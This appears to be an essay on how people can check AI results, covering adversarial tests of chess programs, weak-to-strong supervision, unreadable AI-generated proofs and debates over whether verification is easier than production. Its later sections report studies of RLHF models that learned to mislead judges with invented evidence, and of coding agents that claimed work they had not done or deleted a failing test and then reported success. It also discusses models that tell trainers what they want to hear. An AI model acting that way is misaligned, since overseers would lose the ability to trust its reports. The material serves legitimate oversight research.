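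The researchers also played the move Leela recommended and had Leela evaluate the position again. If the move is the best one, Leela's estimate of the player's chances shouldn't fall much. This check can identify individual bad moves, which an Elo rating can't. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity for checkmate, and after it was played, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

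Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its consistency failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Searching deliberately for these failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. As with KataGo, random tests make a strong program look more reliable than it is against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

Consistency checks can reveal errors, but a system that passes them may still perform badly. A chess program that called every position a draw would pass all these tests and be useless. A model that repeated the same misconception in all its answers would also pass. The checks are therefore most useful alongside a measure on which a useless program would do badly, such as its record in games.

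### Testing the supervisor

These tests all measure the candidate, but researchers can also measure whether a weaker party would supervise it well. To do this, they choose tasks whose answers they know and hide those answers from the supervisor.

In one design, which alignment researchers call sandwiching, the model knows more than its supervisors but less than a group of experts. The supervisors use the model to answer questions in a field such as medicine, and may question it or ask for its arguments. The experts give no help until the end, when they mark the answers. If the supervisors reach the right answers and reject the model's mistakes, their method of supervision has some chance of working when no experts are available.

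Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates had a similar structure, since the researchers knew which statements were true and the judges mostly didn't. Debate helped those judges too, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

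#### Weak models supervising strong ones

The other design replaces the people with a weak model, which makes the experiment cheap to repeat. The weak model labels a set of examples, with mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then compare the stronger model with a copy of itself trained on correct answers. If W is the weak model's accuracy, S the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels, and C the accuracy of the copy, then the share of the gap that weak supervision recovers is:

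(S − W) / (C − W)

If a weak model is right 60% of the time, a stronger model trained on its answers 80%, and a copy of the stronger model trained on correct answers 90%, then weak supervision recovers two thirds of the gap between the weak model and the copy. A stronger model that imitated the weak model, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, and GPT-4 consistently did better than its supervisor. With their best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. So a strong model can avoid some of its supervisor's mistakes, although GPT-4 still lost some of its ability.

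The more recent debate training by Kenton and colleagues allows a similar calculation. Adding a critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy in ordinary training and the accuracy of the model trained on the answer key. Burns and colleagues used a different baseline, so the two results can't be compared directly.

Both designs need someone who knows the right answers, and in parts of physics experts are already finding their own mistakes with the model's help. Researchers can keep running such tests with weaker supervisors, but they then have to assume that people supervising a superhuman model make mistakes like those of a small model supervising a larger one. There is reason to doubt this assumption because the human-written text used to train a large model often contains the correct answer, or something close to it, but no such text exists for a problem that nobody has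 solved. When the model has been trained on such text, a supervisor with bad labels may only need to bring out what the model has already learned.

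## Correct results that people cannot follow

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People may be unable to follow a correct result because it is too long, because it has no pattern they can use, or because its ideas are unfamiliar or badly organised. A better write-up can fix bad organisation but may not help with the other problems.

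### A proof that is merely long

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if you colour every whole number red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. You can avoid this when colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not from 1 to 7,825.

The colouring itself is a short proof of the possible half. The impossible half is a claim about every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,825, more than 10^2,300 in all. A program deals with these colourings in large groups by following forced choices. If 3 and 4 are both red, then 5 must be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². When the forced choices require some number to be both colours, the program can rule out that case. Heule and colleagues split the problem into about a million parts and used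 a supercomputer to rule out every one.

*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that the record of this work takes up roughly 200 terabytes and that checking it takes about two days on a computing cluster. A person reading 25 characters a second nonstop would need about 250,000 years to read it. A later proof about colouring sums in five colours was ten times as large.

Each step of the Pythagorean proof is as easy as the one about 13, and the method fits in a paragraph, but there are too many steps for a person to read. A reader who finished them would know that every case fails but might still wonder why the limit is 7,825, and nobody has found a better explanation.

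### Chess endings without a usable pattern

A chess tablebase is a table of perfect play for endings with few pieces. The program that builds it works backwards and needs no judgement about chess. It lists all the positions and marks the checkmates. If a player can move to a checkmate, the position is a win in one move. If every move lets the opponent win, the position is a loss. The program repeats these two rules until it can mark nothing more, and the remaining positions are draws.

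In chess endings with seven pieces, the longest forced win takes 549 moves. Anyone could play through the moves in an evening, but they are hard to understand. Players normally win an ending in stages, for example by driving the enemy king to the edge and then trapping it. In the longest wins, strong players can see no progress for hundreds of moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier record that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

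People do learn from these tables. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook that a program defended perfectly. Browne failed within the 50 moves that the rules allow, but he studied the ending and won the rematch on the fiftieth move. Textbooks had also taught for more than a century that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson built a table showing that the bishops win. So when grandmasters can't explain a win, there may be a pattern that nobody has found yet.

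#### The human window

Donald Michie, a pioneer of AI at Edinburgh, used chess endings to study which kinds of machine knowledge people can use. In the ending with a king and pawn against a king, one program can store the right result for each of 196,608 arrangements of the pieces and look up the one it needs. Another can store only the rules of chess and search ahead to find out whether the pawn can become a queen. Both play perfectly, but no person could memorise the table or carry out the search.

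A chess textbook teaches the same ending with a few rules. For example, if the attacking king reaches the sixth rank directly in front of its pawn, the attacker wins, unless the pawn is at the edge of the board. A player who knows these rules has to calculate only a few moves ahead.

Michie calls the range between the two programs the human window. Knowledge falls inside the window if a person can manage the memory and calculation needed to use it. The 549-move win falls outside the window in both of its known forms. The table is too big to remember, and the short program that generates it requires far too much calculation.

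Knowledge can be correct and compact and still fall outside the window. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan wrote a program that worked out rules for a chess ending from a large set of solved positions. The rules were accurate and fast, but chess experts couldn't understand them. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett, who worked with Michie, then divided an ending into smaller questions that a chess player would recognise, and had a program find rules for each one. This produced rules that people could read. Michie thought that machines that people must supervise, such as those that run power stations, should have to work inside the window even if this makes them less efficient.

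### Reading the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof has a structure that people can find, unlike the 549-move win, but very little in its code points to it. The 175,187 files average about 99 lines, based on the counts in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Two files contain the whole claim. One states the theorems, and the other proves them by citing results from the rest. The longest chain of files in which each relies on the next has 203 links. Only one file contains comments, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

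Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting everything that the final theorems don't use. This would have removed at most 8% of the code, and the reduced version never compiled. The proof as written therefore uses nearly all the code, though the theorem may not need all of it. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, or over a million lines. The rest builds tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that Mathlib didn't have.

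Yet the 76,000-line rewrite by Luke Sernau and colleagues proves the same theorems with less than half a percent of the code, so most of the bulk must have come from the way Claude wrote the proof. Some of it may be repetition. To examine why there are so many files, the interactive map compares each file with the one before it in its folder to see how much they share. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also full of repetition. Line counts alone can't separate repetition from roundabout reasoning, because a rewrite removes both.

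The team also released a readable edition, with documentation and a guide to navigating it. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. More lines often make an argument easier to follow.

#### The page count

Three days after the release, Alpöge admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for the prose version was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real number as 60,000. At a minute a page, reading it full-time would take about six months instead of two years. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

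The joke also made an estimate wrong. Jay had used the old ratio of pages to code to calculate that the compact edition should correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose. The same calculation with the corrected figure gives about 310 pages. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line of the compact edition probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

#### What the argument does

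Readers worked out the general plan within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into fourteen components and describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps.

The argument compares a weighted count of the primes up to x with the count one would expect. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the difference between the two, and a zero with real part β adds a wave whose height grows like x^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that every wave grows only like x^½, the square root of x. In outline, the proof goes like this:

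1. For arbitrarily large Y, a suitable combination of these differences stays below about x^½ at every point x from Y to Y^(3/2). (The exact ceiling is slightly higher, x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes.)
2. A zero with real part above ½ would break through this ceiling. If a zero had real part 0.6, for example, its wave at x = 10²⁰ would have a height of about 10¹², while the ceiling would be close to 10¹⁰. So no such zero exists.
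3. The zeros are symmetrical, so that one with real part 0.4 would always come with one at 0.6. Since there are none above ½, there are none below it either, apart from the negative even numbers that the hypothesis excludes.

All the difficulty is in the first step. It uses theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form (a kind of highly symmetrical function) into another. Specialists know theta lifts well, but this proof applies about √x of them in a row, or about a thousand when x is a million. The first step also needs results about Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of the solutions of equations.

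Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof uses "the full power of modern developments" in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly told Quanta, as Torres reports, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps in 12 fields and 29% of its links joining two fields.

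These figures are rough because Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, using file names and the names of the results inside. The interactive map's program for assigning files to fields also agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. Still, the general picture explains why reading is slow. A specialist in one field can recognise some of the tools but has to learn the others, and nobody had combined them this way before.

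#### How far readers have got

Rubinstein's guide for human readers grew by about 100 pages in the day between its first and second versions. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and works out the simplest case in full. The guide uses all of its unproved hypotheses to establish that inequality, so the part readers most need explained is the least finished.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians filled the largest lecture theatre in Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years. The rewriting has gone much faster, but people still have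 to learn the mathematics at their own speed.

#### Tao's ordering

Two other results came out on the same day as the Riemann proof, both about whether a moving fluid can develop an infinite speed in a finite time when no outside force acts on it. Alpöge worked on both of them too, with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed the three "in decreasing order of how 'digested' the results currently are":

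| Result | What readers had on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction | A human-readable proof and a Lean version |
| Blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction | A Lean version and a paper that people can read with effort; the strategy is clear, but the paper needs proper rewriting |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

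The Navier–Stokes proof used a strategy that experts had expected. The strategy is to use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution exists nearby. A reader who knows this can see what each part of the paper is for. The Riemann code came with no such plan. All three results had Lean proofs, so they differ here only in how well people understood them.

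### Why length depends on concepts

A theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1936 shows that proofs of the same statement can differ in length far more than the two versions of the Riemann proof do. In first-order logic, a proof about numbers can make claims about all numbers. In second-order logic it can also make claims about all sets of numbers, in third-order logic about all sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel found that moving up one level makes new theorems provable and also allows enormously shorter proofs of some old ones.

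For any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems that both levels can prove but whose shortest proof at the lower level is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof at the higher level. If f(n) = 2ⁿ, such a theorem with a shortest proof of 100 lines at the higher level would need more than 10³⁰ lines at the lower level.

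Adding an axiom has a similar effect, for a reason that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave in 1971. Suppose a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove a statement A, and we form a new system by adding A as an axiom. The new system can prove "A or B" at once for any statement B, because A is an axiom. The old system can prove "A or B" exactly when B follows from the old axioms together with "not A".

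No computable function f limits how much longer the old proofs can be. If one did, a computer could find out whether B follows from the old axioms and "not A" by trying every old proof of "A or B" up to the length that f allows. But no program can decide in general what follows from consistent axioms that are strong enough for arithmetic.

#### Boolos's curious inference

In "A Curious Inference" (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example that anyone can understand. It uses a function with three rules:

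f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

These make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ. f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

In an endless row of dominoes, the first one falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. Domino number f(5, 5) obviously falls. But a first-order proof from these premises can't use a general principle about sets of numbers, so it has to proceed along the row. Boolos showed that even with shortcuts, such a proof needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is too many to write out with all the matter in the universe.

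The proof takes about a page in second-order logic. A number is called reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and also contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. By induction, f(n, x) is reachable whenever n and x are. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too. The set of numbers of the falling dominoes contains 1, and it contains x + 1 whenever it contains x, so it must contain f(5, 5). Because it uses the definition of a reachable number, the proof doesn't require counting along the row.

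The label "second-order" matters less than it seems to, because someone who adds axioms about sets to first-order logic can give the same short proof. Lean's logic also lets people reason about sets, so the Riemann proof wasn't long because its logic was too weak. The short version relies on the same three standard axioms. People can choose different definitions and intermediate theorems within one logic, and a good definition can shorten a proof as "reachable" does in the domino example, though on a smaller scale.

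#### No guarantee of a readable version

An unreadable proof may have a readable counterpart, but it doesn't have to. If every theorem had a proof no longer than some computable function of the length of its statement, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying all proofs up to that length. No program can do this for a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, so some short theorems in any such system have only gigantic proofs. A richer system shortens some of these proofs, but it also has short theorems with only gigantic proofs.

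Yu and Jia think it is plausible that AI systems are producing proofs of this kind. They propose the principle that every proof should have a version that a given reader has the time and ability to follow, without losing too much of the proof's meaning. They admit that this may be false for some proofs, in which case mathematics would divide into a part people can understand and a part they can't.

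The evidence since then has mostly been better than they feared. The Riemann code shrank more than two-hundredfold in five days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that another AI proof in number theory, which ruled out certain troublesome zeros of functions related to zeta, has a three-page version. But people had cared about both questions for decades because of their connections to the rest of mathematics, and those connections may make the questions unusually likely to have good explanations. The Pythagorean triples proof still has no such explanation after ten years. The only general way to be sure that no shorter proof exists is to try all the shorter ones, which is impractical except at very small lengths.

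### Does somebody have to be able to survey a proof?

Philosophers took up this question half a century ago, over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They found a list of arrangements of countries, 1,936 by Yu and Jia's count, and any map that needs five colours must contain at least one of them. They then used the computer to show that the smallest such map can't contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a simpler map could always be extended to the whole map. This contradiction shows that no map needs five colours.

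In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changes what a proof is. Until then, he said, a proof was convincing, it could in principle be turned into a formal derivation, and it was surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole argument and check it. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People believe it because they have evidence that computers are reliable, which is the kind of evidence a physicist has for an experimental result.

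Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems. Eventually he leaves out arguments that are too long for the others to follow and tells them that he has checked the result. He has never been wrong, so "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought that "the computer says" has the same logical form. We have better grounds for trusting the computer, but we are still trusting a source.

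Paul Teller replied in "Computer Proof" (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people recognise one. Surveying an argument is a way of finding out whether it is a proof, so people who use computers for this are changing their method of checking and keeping the same concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in "The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof" (1980), denied that relying on experience in a proof was new. They argued that a mathematician who does a long sum on paper also relies on experience, namely that he usually adds correctly and that the ink doesn't move.

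These replies are good if the worry is about error, and they have become stronger with time. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed one that a proof assistant could check in full. Anyone can also run the proof assistant's kernel themselves, instead of taking the result on someone's word as they had to with Simon. But "surveyable" means both that people can check an argument and that they can take it in, and having a computer check the 633 cases doesn't help anyone understand them.

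The recent version of the dispute is mainly about whether people can understand an argument. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have worked because mathematicians can understand and share them. Each reader can in principle check a proof alone, so it gives them a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. They concede that in practice mathematicians rely on one another for work outside their own areas.

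The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, another number theorist's blog, disagrees. Conrad's view, Persiflage thinks, comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and the alternative was to throw the proof away. Persiflage borrows Daniel Litt's comparison with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. Alpöge has found a book with a proof in it and taken it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. (After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that this makes Alpöge sound too passive.)

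A commenter on the same post points out that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accepted it long before Lean checked it. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single person must be able to follow a whole proof. But each part of the classification had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it, whereas no person had ever understood large parts of the Riemann proof when it came out.

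## Results that people can neither follow nor verify

People could confirm within a day that the Riemann proof was correct because everyone agreed on the rules of inference and a program could apply them. Nobody has rules like these for judging a policy or a research decision.

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to reform its pensions. It might take thirty years to find out whether retirees end up better off, and by then recessions and later governments will have affected the outcome too. Or suppose a laboratory asks which of two research projects to drop, and then nobody learns what the dropped project would have found.

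Paul Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a particular design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse it. Refusing is safer, but people who always refused would permanently give up much of what the system could do for them.

### The tenth-century reader

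If you asked someone in the tenth century how people a thousand years later would cool their houses, they might give clever answers, such as building somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They wouldn't think of the air conditioner, and seeing its blueprint wouldn't help much. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. A reader who doesn't know that a gas's temperature changes with its pressure, or that electricity can turn a motor, would see a box of pipes and have no reason to expect it to cool anything.

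Some alignment researchers call a system strongly uncontainable if it can find strategies that depend on causes people don't yet understand. Even if people saw the exact strategy in advance, they wouldn't expect it to work until somebody taught them the missing facts.

A system can be strongly uncontainable in one area and not in another. At noughts and crosses, even the cleverest opponent can't surprise you, because you can list every game. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold. Human psychology is much less well understood, and new ways of manipulating people have often surprised them, so an AI system seems more likely to find strategies there that people can't recognise.

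An unreadable proof is different because the reader and the author share the rules that connect each line to the next, even though its ideas may be as strange to the reader as a compressor would be in the tenth century. A formal proof that the air conditioner cools houses would need premises about how gases behave. Lean could check that the conclusion followed from those premises, but the tenth-century reader would still have no reason to believe them.

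If somebody built the air conditioner, though, the reader could switch it on and feel cold air within minutes. This would show that it cools the room, but it would reveal only what the reader thought to test. The developers of the CFC gases used in twentieth-century air conditioners had checked for flammability and toxicity, and the gases were not flammable or very toxic. Chemists didn't realise until the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer.

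### Facts that a model holds but nobody can confirm

AI systems sometimes learn facts that people don't know. Flint, in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its people train a model on a few hundred days of observations to predict how the planets move across the sky. They can check each prediction by watching the sky. But if the model has learned something equivalent to the law of gravity, that knowledge is somewhere in its millions of numerical settings, and nobody knows how to read it.

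Christiano calls such knowledge inaccessible information. By his definition, a fact is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model that learns to report checkable facts also comes to report this one correctly. For example, suppose a model predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can compare its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report about that. (Some questions about her thoughts may not even have a single right answer.)

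Trainers could reward the model for describing her thoughts in a way that is plausible and consistent with everything they can check. Two very different models would score well:

- One translates its picture of Alice into words and reports it honestly.
- The other works out which answer the trainers will like best and gives that.

Both models give true answers when trainers can check them, because a false answer would lose reward. The second model may give a false answer when trainers can't check it, and trainers can't use the scores to tell it apart from the first. A capable model could also keep its false answers consistent with one another.

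Christiano worries that a model that predicts its trainers' reactions may be easier to learn than one that reports honestly. A model that understands its training already has what it needs to predict those reactions, whereas honest reporting requires an extra mechanism to put its internal representations into words. Honesty may save only a little work, because an honest model doesn't have to decide whether to tell the truth but still has to decide which true things are relevant and how much detail to give.

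A model trained on next-day forecasts might also make correct forecasts for the next month or year. But if people can't check the longer-range forecasts, they can't tell whether the model's ability extends to them, and a correct forecast is of limited use if they can't distinguish it from an incorrect one.

People could try to rely only on the facts they can check. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. Such a company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither. He doesn't think amplification or debate alone can solve this problem, since some of the knowledge that matters may never appear in the answers to any of the smaller questions they break a problem into.

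### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano is nevertheless the best-known defender of the view that checking is usually easier than producing, in research as well as elsewhere. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples that support this view. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but checking whether it works doesn't take long.

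A second model can also help people check results. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but that they can judge a possible bug much more easily if a second model points it out. This works only if the second model can find the flaw, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can find it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who also work on alignment, think that checking often fails because the checker doesn't know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) argues that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had never noticed. Desks and chairs, for example, often hold people's necks at an awkward angle, and people don't connect this with the pain they feel later.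 Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI systems.

#### Why complexity theory doesn't settle it

The conjecture that P and NP differ can't show that checking is easy in general, though some people cite it to defend Christiano's view. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. If the two differ, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. But the conjecture only concerns problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition.

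Many practical problems don't belong to any such class, because nobody has stated them precisely. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that is best by his own long-term values. Faster computers wouldn't help, because he can't write down what a program should look for. A mathematical proof that a certain fridge is best wouldn't help either, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

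Producing a result can even be easier than checking it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. The usual reply is that a checker can reject any program that is too hard to judge and ask for another. That works if enough good answers are easy to check. If the best answers all depend on ideas the checker doesn't know, as the design of an air conditioner would have for someone in the tenth century, the checker will reject those too.

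#### Easier or good enough

A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that his examples show only that checking isn't easy, while Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing. A buyer may never notice some of a fridge's faults, but would find it much harder to build a better fridge. Another commenter thinks the post misdescribes Christiano, who doesn't believe that checking is generally easy.

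Wentworth replies that his argument requires only one property that is both necessary for safety and hard to check, because people can't safely delegate the job of ensuring such a property. One of his candidates is whether an AI system is deceiving people as part of a longer plan. His critic answers that some forms of deception are detectable, and that catching them would give developers evidence about how often their training methods produce deception.

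I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions, and three cases make this clearer.

#### A proof, a program and a plan

Formal proofs are the best case for Christiano's view that checking a result is easier than finding it. Lean's kernel can check a proof that it could never have found. Wentworth's point applies only to the statement being proved, which a careless reader may misunderstand. Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check than formal ones, as the markers of First Proof discovered, but they are still much easier to check than to find.

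How easily a customer can check software depends on the property they care about. They can quickly see whether an app does what they wanted, but it is harder to tell whether a large piece of C code from a contractor has security holes. A proof assistant could help in principle, but Wentworth argues that stating exactly what the code should do is often as much work as writing it. Customers who write the code themselves can also stick to techniques they understand, whereas a contractor's code may use any technique.

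How well people can check work also depends on how much of it they are judging at once. One commenter, a programmer, finds it hard to judge a single step a colleague has taken in the middle of a task. A finished piece of code is easier to review than to write. But the programmer often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build, and is even less sure about the direction of the whole company.

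The pension plan is Wentworth's strongest example. Officials can check its arithmetic, confirm that the studies it cites exist and ask lawyers whether it is legal. This is much less work than drafting a plan, so Christiano's comparison still holds. But the plan could pass all of these checks and still leave people poorer in thirty years, perhaps through an effect on saving that nobody thought to ask about. Someone deciding whether to adopt the plan needs to know whether the checks are good enough, not just that they take less work than drafting it.

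### When people approve wrong answers

A judge who makes random mistakes is still useful, because the mistakes partly cancel out over many cases. Training a model on the judge's ratings can make the mistakes systematic by rewarding errors the judge tends to miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model with rewards based on human ratings. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests.

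For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards. One imitated judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. Training raised people's approval in every case but barely changed how often the model was right:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' errors, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
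|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. Less effort by the judges doesn't explain it either, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

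After training, the model was better at defending wrong answers. Before, it sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics about academic publishing, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing with it.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the earlier model's, so judges had to rely more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but people could easily find the mistake only in the earlier model's program.

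When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with the flawed reward.

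The experiment has limits. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time. In the programming task, the model was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and because it agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another. This model therefore learned from an imitation of how people check programs rather than from their ratings.

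Kenton and colleagues later found the same pattern with a model as the judge. Other recent studies compare what an agent reports with what it did. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything, so roughly half of all runs produced a misleading report. These runs missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

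Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

These reports are easier to check than the arguments in Wen's experiment, because a log shows which files the agent opened and what it deleted. People can use the log to prove that a review was incomplete, but not that a complete review was good.

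### What AI research agents report

Research is harder to judge, because a paper can describe every experiment accurately and still draw a bad conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

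The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. The agents' AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a different approach. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

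The human graders were confident in their verdicts, but they knew who had written the papers and had already spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers are less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Checking research may therefore be much easier for someone who has already done similar research, but no one has done that for a superhuman result.

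*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. Agents had to invent a training method and show that it improved a model's scores. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that the agents had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help.

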